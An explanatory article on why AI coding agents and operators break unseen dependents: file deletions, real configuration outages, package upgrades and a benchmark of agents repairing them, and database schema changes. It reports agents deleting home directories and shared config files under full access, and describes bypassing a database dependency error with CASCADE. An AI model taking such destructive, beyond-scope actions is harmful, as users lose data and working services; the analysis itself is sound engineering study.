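An agent can be wrong about a path that it wrote itself. Programs find a user's home directory through the HOME variable. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the usual case, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026), the model was running with full access and no sandbox, tried to redefine HOME as a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. Such a command looks harmless, but what it deletes depends on the value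 of HOME when it runs. Claude Code's auto mode now asks the user before a forced deletion whose target is a variable it can't resolve, according to Anthropic's release notes.

Some programs load whatever they find in a certain folder. Many applications treat each file in a plug-in folder as an extra feature, and Git runs scripts called *hooks* if they are in the right place. The code names only the folder, so a search for a plug-in's file name finds nothing. If an agent deletes the plug-in, the program often starts normally but without that feature. If the agent deletes a hook that ran tests before each commit, the next commit skips the tests and finishes faster than usual, with no error. To find such a dependency, an agent would have to search for the folder's name and for code that lists folders. That search fails when the folder's name comes from a setting or when the program that reads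 the folder is installed elsewhere.

### Home directories and shared tools

Many programs look for their settings at a fixed place in the home directory and fall back on defaults if they find nothing. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent was installing an MCP server, a connector that gives AI agents extra tools. It corrupted the file that held the settings for all such servers and then deleted it. The user lost the configuration and access tokens of every server, including those unrelated to the task. The agent would have seen the other servers' entries if it had read the file before deleting it. When a settings file doesn't make clear which program it belongs to, the agent has to check the documentation of each installed program, and a user's private scripts have no documentation.

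Several projects often share the same compilers, language interpreters and caches of downloaded packages. For example, a Python project usually has its own "virtual environment", which on Unix normally links to an interpreter installed elsewhere, even though it looks self-contained. If an agent removes that interpreter to free space or fix a version conflict, every environment that links to it stops working.

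A Linux package manager can simulate a removal and list the other packages it would remove. The list covers only software that the package manager installed, so it omits programs the user compiled by hand and projects that will need a removed compiler the next time someone builds them.

### Deleted files that still work

On Unix, a file's name is a folder entry that points to the file's contents, and deleting the file removes that entry. The system frees the contents only when no names are left and no running program has the file open.

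Suppose a payment server opens a file of exchange rates when it starts and keeps it open. An agent then deletes the file. The server can still read the rates, so payments go through and the agent's tests pass. Eleven days later, the machine restarts after a security update. The server tries to open the file by name, gets the error "No such file or directory" and stops.

Writing to a deleted file is riskier than reading one. If the server has a log or a small database open when the agent deletes it, the server's writes still succeed, but everything it has written disappears when it closes the file.

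The command `lsof` shows which programs have a file open, and `lsof +L1` lists deleted files that a program still has open. On Linux, an administrator can recover the contents of such a file while the program keeps it open. Restarting the server to check that it is healthy would destroy the last copy, because that closes the file.

Running `lsof` before a deletion is a sensible check, but it lists only the files that programs have open at that moment. Many programs read their settings at start-up and then close the file, so they don't appear in the list but will fail at the next restart. `lsof` also misses a monthly job that isn't running now, which will fail at its next run. Without administrator rights, it may leave out other users' programs too. Windows usually refuses to delete a file that another program has open, so the agent gets an immediate error, but this doesn't protect closed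 files.

People sometimes decide that such checks aren't worth the trouble. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clear out what his agents left in `/tmp`, a shared folder for temporary files, without deleting anything still in use. As Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* recounts, Claude Fable suggested detecting which agents were running and delaying the deletion of their files. Guillemot told it that the code was far too complicated. (The accident in the headline had a different cause, a variable that a test reused in its clean-up step.)

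An agent can also delete files that its own session depends on. Inklings Codex's *Worktree Cleanup CWD Trap* describes agents that remove the worktree their shell is working in. Every later command in the session fails because the shell tries to start it in a folder that no longer exists.

### Does it help to search for references first?

The usual advice is to search for references to a file before deleting it. This finds many overlooked dependents, such as a script in the same repository that names the file, and searching cron tables and service definitions finds more. But searching for the file's name isn't enough when a program assembles the path from parts or loads whatever is in a plug-in folder. In the September case, a search for references to the mirror would not have revealed the danger.

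Searching does little to find dependent programs that the agent can't access. An ordinary user can't read another user's cron table, and an agent can't search a server it has no login for. A sandbox makes the search harder, because an agent that can see only its project folder can't delete anything outside it but also can't find the outside programs that use files in the folder.

An empty result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five old files still has a dependent, and that a search finds it 60% of the time. For a file whose search comes back empty, the chance that something still needs it is

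(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

That is less than half the original risk, and it may be acceptable for one file. If the agent deletes ten such files and the risks are independent, the chance of breaking something is about 61%.

A search won't find a dependent that was never recorded, such as an accountant who copies figures from an exported file, but the time the file was last read may suggest that someone still uses it. Most file systems can store this time, and a recent date on a supposedly abandoned export is a good reason to ask around before deleting it. But the date doesn't show who read the file, and many systems update it only about once a day or not at all. A backup program can also reset it, as can an agent that searches the file's contents for references.

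## How does one configuration change take down services that seem unrelated?

Deleting a file harms the programs that open it, but a configuration change can do damage much further away, because thousands of machines may read the same setting within seconds and one program's output is often another's input. *Configuration* means the values a program reads, such as permissions, limits, network routes and lists of rules, as opposed to the code it runs. Much of what outsiders know about such failures comes from *post-mortems*, the reports that companies publish after an outage. Companies want to look competent when they write about their own mistakes, but these reports give times and mechanisms in far more detail than users' complaints about agents do.

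### A limit that nobody connected to the change

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, which Cloudflare (2025) traces to a change in database permissions.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began letting users of a database cluster see descriptions of some underlying tables. The users could already read those tables, and making the access explicit would let the engineers control each user's queries more precisely. Another part of the company ran a query that looked up a table's columns using the table's name, without specifying the database. The query had returned each column once, but after the change it also returned the columns of the underlying tables.

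The results went into a "feature file", a list of the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network. The program on those machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The enlarged file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed because it had no code to handle the error. Visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

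Cloudflare's published numbers don't fully explain the crash. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. Cloudflare writes in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that its rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the file more than tripled or it contained rows not counted in the 60.

Every link in this chain was inside one company's systems, so it counts here as overlooked by the engineers, but it was still hard to find. The query worked only because certain rows were missing from its results, and nothing in the permission settings recorded that anyone relied on their absence. An engineer could have found the query by searching for uses of the database's column list. She would then have had to notice what the query left out, follow its results into the file, and compare the file's length with a limit in a different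 program.

Customers on an older version of the program saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors.

Diagnosis took longer than repair. Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28, though its text gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers weren't confident that the file was responsible until 13:37. They had suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own network, happened to fail at the same time. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and everything else by 17:06, about five and a half hours after them. A plan Cloudflare (2025) published a month later gives the length of the failure as about two hours and ten minutes, which matches neither interval.

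### Code that had never run

Two changes, made two weeks apart, together caused Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a program called Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and stays within the customer's quota.

On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. Nothing failed during the release because the code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control then crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region because the new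 code needed a value that was missing.

Either change would have been harmless without the other. The code would have worked in any test that lacked such a policy, and a reviewer could have spotted the problem with the policy only by knowing about code that had never run. Google's engineers had prepared a switch to turn off the new checks, but had not put the code behind a *feature flag*, a setting that enables new code for a small group first. According to the report, a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

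Finding the cause took ten minutes, and switching off the faulty checks everywhere took about 40. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest needed up to two hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google's first summary, recorded in TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025), gives a total of three hours. GitLab, a code-hosting company that uses Google Cloud, reports two hours and 56 minutes for its own service in its *Incident Review* (2025). Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists seven hours and 27 minutes because the monitoring site counted until Google marked the whole incident as resolved.

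### Repair tools that need the broken system

Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud too, so they lost their alarms along with their services. Engineers call this a *circular dependency*, where repairing a system requires a tool that depends on that system. It causes no trouble while everything works, so people don't discover it through ordinary use.

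Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is a classic example. According to Facebook (2021), it began during routine maintenance of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess its capacity disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

Servers in Facebook's smaller facilities answer DNS queries, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Engineers had programmed these servers to stop announcing themselves to the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, since that usually means a facility has a bad connection. The rule makes sense for one facility, but when the whole backbone went down, it took effect at every facility at once. Nobody on the internet could find the servers, even though they were still running.

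The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate one they kept for emergencies, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on DNS. They had to send people to the buildings, where measures against intruders slowed the work. The apps were unavailable for more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis*. Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command, tool and bug remain unknown, and that Facebook declined to add to its account.

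A recovery system's dependence on production can also cause harm. In November 2026, services at a disaster-recovery site belonging to Workday, a provider of payroll and personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and left the data inconsistent. Hochstein (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Incidents in the news* from what Workday had told its customers.

An AI agent can create the same trap on one machine. If it tightens the firewall on a remote server and the new rule blocks its only connection, it can't send the command to undo the change. Network engineers guard against this by setting a timer on the device before they make a change. If nobody confirms within ten minutes that everything works, the device restores the old settings. This works even if the change cuts off the network, and the engineers don't have to predict what it might break.

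### An outage without a new change

Reviewing each change before release cannot prevent every outage of this kind. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon's AWS sells and also uses itself, became unreachable in northern Virginia, although nobody had just released a change that a reviewer could have stopped. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a flaw in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records.

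One program regularly writes plans for which servers should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of another program apply them independently. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy applied a much newer plan and then began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted that old plan, even though it was now in use. This emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the system in a state that blocked further automatic updates, so people had to repair it by hand.

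The clean-up was based on the assumption that old plans were no longer needed. An agent that deletes the oldest files in a folder makes the same assumption, and fails the same way if something has just started using one of them again.

DynamoDB failed from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but the effects lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after the failure began. The system that starts new virtual servers holds a "lease" on each physical machine, which it renews through checks that depend on DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers did not finish restoring the leases until 5:28 a.m.

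Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, also couldn't use certain login credentials in any region of the world, because Redshift looked up user groups through a service in Virginia. AWS's support site locked out legitimate customers too. Its designers had built it to bypass the account-data system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site accepted it.

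### Changing a small share first

The standard protection against unknown dependents is a *staged rollout*, in which engineers apply a change to a small share of machines or customers, say 1%, and watch error rates and complaints. If nothing looks wrong, they extend it to 10%, then half, then everyone. If something breaks, they reverse the change while most users are still unaffected. They don't need to know in advance what depends on the thing they are changing.

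When a faulty change takes effect gradually, even by accident, engineers can sometimes stop it before it does all its damage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic clean-up task for customers' *prefixes*, blocks of internet addresses that customers bring to Cloudflare's network. The task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the value of that filter blank, so the server returned every prefix. The task then worked through the list, deleting prefixes and the settings attached to them. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC, when an engineer stopped it.

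At that pace, withdrawing all of them would have taken more than three hours, whereas a single command would have withdrawn them at once. Recovery was still slow because some customers had lost only their announcements to the internet, while others had lost settings that engineers had to restore on every machine. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline, which ends at 23:03, adds up to five hours and seven minutes.

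The task acted on the wrong prefixes, so the outage came from a wrong target rather than a hidden dependency. Of the outages described here, it most resembles an agent's mistake, such as the deletions caused by a badly set HOME variable.

### Why the first share can look healthy

A staged rollout catches a problem only if the first group of servers includes software that the change breaks and someone is monitoring for that kind of failure. Suppose a company has 2,000 servers, and a new setting breaks an old billing module that runs on 20 of them. If the company first updates 1% of its servers, chosen at random, the chance that none of them runs the module is about 82%. If it first updates 10%, that chance falls to about 12%.

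Now suppose the company's monitoring counts error pages, while the module's failures mostly appear as wrong figures in a nightly file, so that staff would notice a broken module only half the time. The chance that the 10% share reveals the problem is then

0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, or 44%.

If the module runs only on the last day of the month, watching for one day will usually reveal nothing, however large the share of servers. Some dependents aren't in any share. For example, a finance team's dashboard that reads the output of all 2,000 servers may show figures that are 1% wrong, and nobody will notice until the rollout is complete.

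Google's rollout in May 2025 reached every region without trouble because none of them had the policy that would have triggered the fault.

At Microsoft, a much longer period of observation failed to reveal a defect before it caused an outage in November 2026. In July, the company began rolling out a fix for the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its online office software. The fix contained a defect that made servers stop responding under certain loads. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports, based on the company's preliminary account, that the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm. Laboratory tests had missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, while the defect had a greater effect on newer machines with more processor cores.

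Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November, according to Microsoft's final report (2026): maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the video-meeting service Teams had moved to these servers, and North American use was at its peak. The preliminary account had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue from the day before. Each server that failed passed its load to the others, and in less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that the company recorded almost 24 hours of active impact, from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day.

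Microsoft's normal tools couldn't quickly reverse the change because it was several months old, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code, apply it to groups of servers, and restart them.

Cloudflare's permission change of November 2025 was a staged rollout too, but the stages were in the wrong place. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, while every feature file it produced went to the whole network. Suppose they had updated 10% of the cluster, and each five-minute file came from a randomly chosen part of it. The chance of at least one bad file within an hour would be

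1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, or 72%,

and a bad file would reach every machine. This mixture of good and bad files also explains why the network kept recovering and failing again, which misled the engineers. To limit the damage, Cloudflare would have had to distribute the file in stages as well.

Changing one unit at a time does not prevent a widespread outage if a single faulty unit can overload something that all the others share. In November 2026, a contractor was replacing routers in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) communications network. Senate Democrats believed the contractor had installed about 400 of more than 3,600, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). On 13 November, after the contractor installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds flooded the network and overwhelmed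 25-year-old routers elsewhere. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of 22 regional control centres, and the government stopped flights nationwide. The FAA now blames a faulty installation, according to Associated Press' *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say* (2026).

### What is a fair standard for an agent?

These specialists missed the links even though they were working on their own systems, with access to the code, the monitoring and the colleagues who had built them. It would be unreasonable to call an agent unfit to change configuration because it might have missed the same links. The agent should be judged against a competent operator who makes the same change with the same access and the same time to check for dependencies.

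Post-mortems can't settle that comparison because they leave out the changes that went well, as complaints about agents do. They also can't show that AI is already causing such outages. Hochstein lists nine incidents that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that the outages were related to fixing security vulnerabilities, but he found explicit reports of such work only in the agency's own case. Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools in its outage, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

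An agent may be better than an operator at tracing dependencies through code. Following Cloudflare's query into the feature file and comparing the result with the limit of 200 is tedious, but an agent with access to all the code could do it for every query that reads the column list. Someone would have to ask it to, though, and the agent would have to recognise that a change in permissions can alter a query's output. Reading more code would have helped much less at Microsoft, where the failure depended on a combination of traffic and hardware that the company's own load tests had not produced.

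An agent is less able to monitor the effects of a change after making it. The first errors at Cloudflare came 23 minutes after the permission change. Google deployed its new code two weeks before the policy that crashed it, and Microsoft's defect was in place for more than three months before anything triggered it. An agent that makes a change, runs some checks and ends its session would have reported success in all three cases. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the session, and whoever receives the alarm needs a record of what the agent changed.

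An agent that makes more changes than an operator will cause more outages, even if both have the same outage rate per change.

Many of the improvements the companies announced are meant to limit the damage from unexpected failures without shrinking H(x), the set of unknown dependents. Cloudflare decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as customers' files, and to add more switches that turn off a feature worldwide. After the February outage, it also planned a mechanism to stop any process from withdrawing prefixes too fast or too broadly. Google promised to copy global data in steps, and to let requests through when a quota check itself fails.

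Cloudflare says it has since completed the work that would have prevented its two global outages of late 2025. It is harder to make that claim about future outages, whose causes are not yet known. The clean-up task that withdrew customers' prefixes in February 2026 was part of the same programme and was meant to replace a risky manual step with a safer automatic one.

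## Why do package upgrades break code that the upgrade did not touch?

A *package* is a bundle of reusable code that its maintainers publish, usually through a central registry such as npm for JavaScript or Maven Central for Java. To upgrade one, an agent edits a version number and runs an install command, which may replace thousands of lines of code that other people wrote. Both the project and its other packages may rely on how the old code behaved, so the upgrade can break them even if the install shows no errors.

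### Packages that nobody chose

A project lists the packages it needs, its *direct* dependencies, in a file called a *manifest*. Those packages need others, which may need still more. These further packages are the project's *transitive* dependencies, and the install command fetches them along with the direct ones.

Sometimes two packages need different versions of a third. Suppose a project uses packages A and B, where A needs version 1 of package C, and B needs D, which needs version 2 of C. Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, chooses the version that is fewest steps from the project, so D runs with version 1. If D calls a function that only version 2 has, it crashes. Upgrading A can break D by changing which version of C Maven chooses, even though nobody edited D and the project's manifest doesn't list D.

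*BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a real mismatch of this kind. A Java project upgraded jackson-databind, a package for converting data to and from the JSON format, from version 2.10.5.1 to 2.14.1. The project's own code still compiled, but the new version needed a class that was missing from the installed copy of a companion package, jackson-core. Sixteen tests that had passed before the upgrade failed with the same error. The installed jackson-core was probably too old to contain the class, which often happens when someone upgrades only one of the two packages, although *BreakGuard* says that jackson-core had removed it.

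A project can also directly call a transitive package, one it has only because another package depends on it, without listing it in the manifest. *Implicit, Yet Impactful* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such undeclared use in 508 of 1,157 popular Java libraries (44%) and in 109 of 972 modules from GitHub projects (11%). One module of the data platform Dinky encodes data with commons-codec, one of its 142 transitive packages, without declaring it. If an agent removes or upgrades the package that brings in commons-codec, the encoding may stop working. An agent that reads only the manifest will miss this dependency, although commons-codec appears by name in the code that uses it. Maven's plug-in for finding undeclared packages failed on 575 of the 972 modules, so the researchers wrote their own analysis.

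The best-known accident with transitive packages was caused by a removal rather than an upgrade. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed his packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. Another of them was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and many of their developers had never heard of it. Programs already running kept working, but new installations failed until npm restored the package a few hours later. npm then made it harder for maintainers to withdraw packages that others use.

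### What a version number promises

Many maintainers number their releases by a convention called *semantic versioning*, or SemVer. A version has three numbers, as in 4.2.1. Maintainers raise the first (*major*) when they change the public interface in a way that can break existing users' code, the second (*minor*) when they add a compatible feature, and the third (*patch*) when they fix a bug compatibly. While the major number is 0, they may change anything.

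Manifests often specify a range of versions. In npm, `^4.2.1` allows any version from 4.2.1 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. Two people who install the same project a month apart may therefore get different code, though neither has changed anything.

A *lockfile* prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and transitive, usually with a checksum that reveals tampering. But an agent that runs into an installation error may delete the lockfile and generate a new one, which is common advice on programming forums. Every package can then move to the newest version that its range allows, so an attempt to fix one package can upgrade dozens. These changes appear in the new lockfile, which few reviewers read. npm also leaves lockfiles out of published packages, so a library's maintainers may test it with one set of transitive versions while its users install another.

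SemVer lets tools upgrade packages automatically within a version range, on the assumption that minor and patch releases won't break anything. But maintainers choose the version number based on what they believe about their change, and registries generally publish whatever number they choose. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* and concluded that minor and patch releases routinely break the projects that use them. The Jackson upgrade, for example, left the major number at 2. The review also found that transitive packages are the largest source of breakage that reaches users.

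Even a maintainer who follows SemVer exactly can break someone's code, because SemVer covers only the declared public interface. According to *Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. Suppose a function returns names in alphabetical order only because of how it happens to store them, and a user therefore doesn't sort the list. A faster version that returns the same names in a different order is compatible under SemVer but breaks that user's program.

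Hyrum's law explains why an agent can't work out D(x), the set of dependents a change can affect, from the interface alone. A search will find the function call in the program that skips sorting, but nothing in the program or the documentation records that it needs the order. To discover that, the agent would have to ask what would happen if the order changed. The law is a rule of thumb. Nobody could follow it literally, because every bug fix would then count as a breaking change, and it may not hold for a package with three users.

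### Breakage that passes the tests

An upgrade that removes a function usually causes an obvious failure, because code that calls it fails to compile or crashes at startup. If the upgrade keeps the function but changes its behavior, the code still compiles and may pass every test.

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from commons-text, a Java package for handling text. One of its functions splits a text into pieces and returns them as a list. In version 1.9, the caller could add items to the list or remove them. For version 1.10, a maintainer simplified the code by replacing two lines with a standard shortcut that returns a list of fixed size. A test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for two fruits passes with either version, but code elsewhere in the program that later adds a third fruit to the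 list crashes with 1.10. Users reported the fault, and the maintainers fixed it.

Most collections of broken upgrades also leave out those that break something no test checks. Raj and colleagues drew on BUMP, a set of 571 Java upgrades that each turned a working build into a failing one. Of these, 188 (33%) failed when the tests ran, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as code that no longer compiled. BUMP would not include an upgrade that broke only untested behavior, because the build would still pass.

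According to Monce and colleagues, Hejderup and Gousios deliberately inserted faults into the dependencies of 262 Java projects and then ran the projects' tests. The tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. If the faults introduced by real upgrades resembled these, tests would miss slightly more than half of those in direct dependencies and about two-thirds of those in indirect ones.

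Monce and colleagues report a much higher rate in a smaller experiment, where tests caught 89% of 158 faults. But they planted faults only in functions that the tests reached, and each fault was drastic, emptying a function so that it returned nothing or zero. The tests still missed 17 of these faults, which makes the result more worrying than reassuring. They also built a tool that records every value passing between a project and a package during the tests, then compares the records from before and after an upgrade. The tool caught 96% of the faults, though it too can observe only the code that the tests run.

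An agent could write the missing tests itself before upgrading. Raj and colleagues had three language models write tests for each place where a project calls a package, then ran those tests on 89 upgrades from BUMP that had broken existing tests. With the most successful model and prompt, the new tests detected 27 of the 89 (30%), at about $0.90 per detection. They mostly caught crashes and rarely detected a changed result. Newer systems may do better, since the models tested, which included GPT-4o, are well behind current ones. They would still have to decide which behaviours are worth checking.

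### From glob 8 to glob 10

*Update from Hell* introduces DepBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can repair code that an upgrade has broken. One of its tasks comes from js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for web archives. js-wacz uses glob, a package that finds files whose names match a pattern. Dependabot, a program that proposes upgrades automatically, opened a pull request to upgrade glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The pull request changed only the manifest and the lockfile.

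With version 8, js-wacz imported one object called `glob` and called the function `glob.sync` on it. Version 10 no longer offers that object, and the equivalent function has the name `globSync`. A developer therefore had to change two lines:

```
import glob from 'glob'          →  import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (... of glob.sync(path))     →  for (... of globSync(path))
```

One of the project's tests also used `glob.sync` to count the files it expected, so the developer changed the test too. This case is easy because the new major version number indicated that the upgrade might break code, the failure was obvious, and a text search for "glob" would have found both places.

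A request like this one mixes several kinds of change, and a benchmark has to show that the failure really comes from the upgrade. The researchers separate the project before the upgrade (b), the new version numbers (m), the developer's repair (c) and the updated tests (t). They keep a task only if four combinations give these results:

| Combination | Required result | For glob |
|---|---|---|
| b | passes | The old code works with version 8 |
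| b + m + t | fails | The old code asks version 10 for an object it lacks |
| b + m + c + t | passes | The new code works with version 10 |
| b + c + t | fails | The new code asks version 8 for `globSync`, which it lacks |

The last row excludes tasks in which the developer fixed something unrelated to the package, because that fix would also work without the upgrade. But the check can't show that every part of the repair was necessary. If a developer adapted the code to a new version and also renamed an unrelated setting, and the tests covered both changes, the task would still meet all four conditions. An agent that handled the upgrade perfectly would then fail the tests because it didn't guess the new name.

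### How well do agents repair upgrades?

The researchers started with 4,660 upgrade requests that bots had opened and developers had merged after further work on the code or tests. They kept only 203: 68 that used npm or yarn, 65 Maven, 40 Go, 20 Rust's Cargo and 10 Python. They gave an agent the project as it was before the upgrade and told it to perform the upgrade within an hour. It could read the package's documentation but not the developers' repair or the updated tests.

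Ten combinations of model and harness attempted every task once. The table gives the number of tasks that each one solved.

| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 81 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | – | 79 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | – | 53 | 57 |

The best of the ten combinations solved 49.3% of the tasks, and 65 tasks were not solved by any of them. GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks with the Copilot CLI harness than with Claude Code. These rates don't apply to upgrades in general, because the researchers deliberately left out routine upgrades that need no code changes. Questionable tests probably don't explain the low scores, because the best combination solved only 66 (42%) of the 156 tasks whose tests check the package's behaviour most directly.

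The incomplete migrations described earlier were the most common failure, occurring in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed runs. In 31.5%, the agent's code ran but produced the wrong result, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. Language models labelled the failures, and a run could have more than one label. The two models that labelled every run agreed only moderately, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

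Agents can leave a migration incomplete, as two agents using GPT-5.5 did when upgrading a package for communicating with GitLab. The new version uses a larger integer type for IDs. The agents changed the type where their project calls the package, but not in a helper function that later converted the IDs back to the old type. They overlooked the helper even though the package's migration guide describes the change and every affected line was in the repository.

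A failure in ArcadeDB, a database, is harder to judge. The task upgraded Gremlin, a query engine that ArcadeDB includes, from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. Under the SemVer convention, which projects don't have to follow, this upgrade should be backward compatible, but Gremlin's upgrade guide lists a breaking change. Adding 1 to the largest number that a 64-bit integer can hold now causes an error. Two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour and failed because the developers' tests required the error. The instruction, which follows the same template for all tasks, didn't specify which behaviour to keep. An application that queries ArcadeDB and relies on the old result might have kept working with the agents' version and broken with the developers'.

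The researchers turned what they had learned from the failures into a page of written instructions called DepUpgrader. It tells an agent to:

- confirm the new version in the manifest and lockfile;
- list each old function with its replacement and the evidence for it, from the documentation or the installed code;
- search for imports, calls, aliases and wrappers, and update them consistently;
- run the tests after the last edit and search again for remnants of the old interface.

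With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 of the 203 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99, gains of 7.4 and 3.0 percentage points. Codex's six extra tasks could easily be due to chance, and the researchers tested the instructions on the same tasks whose failures had inspired them. The advice to read documentation may not be the part that helps, because in the original runs Codex looked up documentation in 97 tasks and Copilot CLI in only 18, yet they solved almost the same number. The second search for remnants seems more promising, since it directly addresses the most common failure. Even with the instructions, Copilot CLI left 88 tasks unsolved.

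### Dependents outside the repository

DepBench measures only whether the upgraded project passes its own tests, not whether the upgrade breaks anything that depends on the project, such as an application that sends queries to ArcadeDB. Some languages limit this risk. The GitLab functions whose types the agents had to change are in a folder named `internal`, which Go doesn't let other projects import, so changing them couldn't stop other projects from compiling. When an agent upgrades a package inside a published library, though, the library's next release may give its users new transitive versions and new behaviour. Public registries show some of those users, but the agent can't check private projects. The operator of an online service can switch off an old interface for an hour to see who complains (a brownout), but a library's maintainers can't do that to copies that other people have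 already installed.

Large companies can see more of the code that depends on their own, but can still miss some. Spotify sets the versions of many common Java packages in one shared file and tests the packages' compatibility whenever someone proposes changing the file. This should prevent mismatches like the one in Jackson. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that automation has produced around half of the company's proposed code changes since mid-2024.

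Singer writes in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026) that one automated upgrade passed Spotify's checks but failed in production, causing trouble for listeners. He doesn't name the package, explain what the checks missed or say whether an AI agent made the change, so we can't tell from this case which kind of dependency was involved. But passing the checks wasn't enough, even at a company with years of practice in automated upgrades and nearly 3,000 services in production.

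Spotify is strengthening its checks in response, but Singer also describes measures that don't depend on predicting what will break. The company is expanding its capacity to reverse changes, and it now schedules automated changes for the owning team's working hours, when somebody is there to notice problems. Package upgrades are usually easy to undo, because restoring the old manifest, lockfile and code and then reinstalling brings back the earlier versions, provided the registry still has them. Undoing an upgrade is much harder if the new version has rewritten stored data in a format that the old version can't read.

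## How do database schema changes break readers the agent does not know about?

A change to a shared database is harder to undo than most package upgrades, because it alters stored data and the names other programs use to find it. A database's *schema* describes its tables, their columns, the type of value each column holds, and rules such as "every order must have a customer". Developers change it with a *schema migration*, usually a short script in SQL, the standard language for databases. An agent can write one in seconds, and renaming a column takes one line.

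### An interface without a list of users

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a table that its own application reads and writes. Other programs and people have since started to read the table too. A nightly job copies it to a *data warehouse*, a separate database for analysis. A fraud detector subscribes to a *change feed*, a stream that reports every row added or changed. The finance team has a dashboard of monthly sales, and three analysts have saved queries on their laptops. They all use the table as an interface, though its owners never declared it one, and anyone with a login can start relying on any column.

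The database does record some dependents, including *views*, which are saved queries that other queries can use like tables. It also records which columns each view needs. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, returns an error when a command would drop a column that a view needs. The error shows the agent that the view depends on the column, but if the agent adds the word `CASCADE` to the command to get past the error, PostgreSQL drops the view along with the column.

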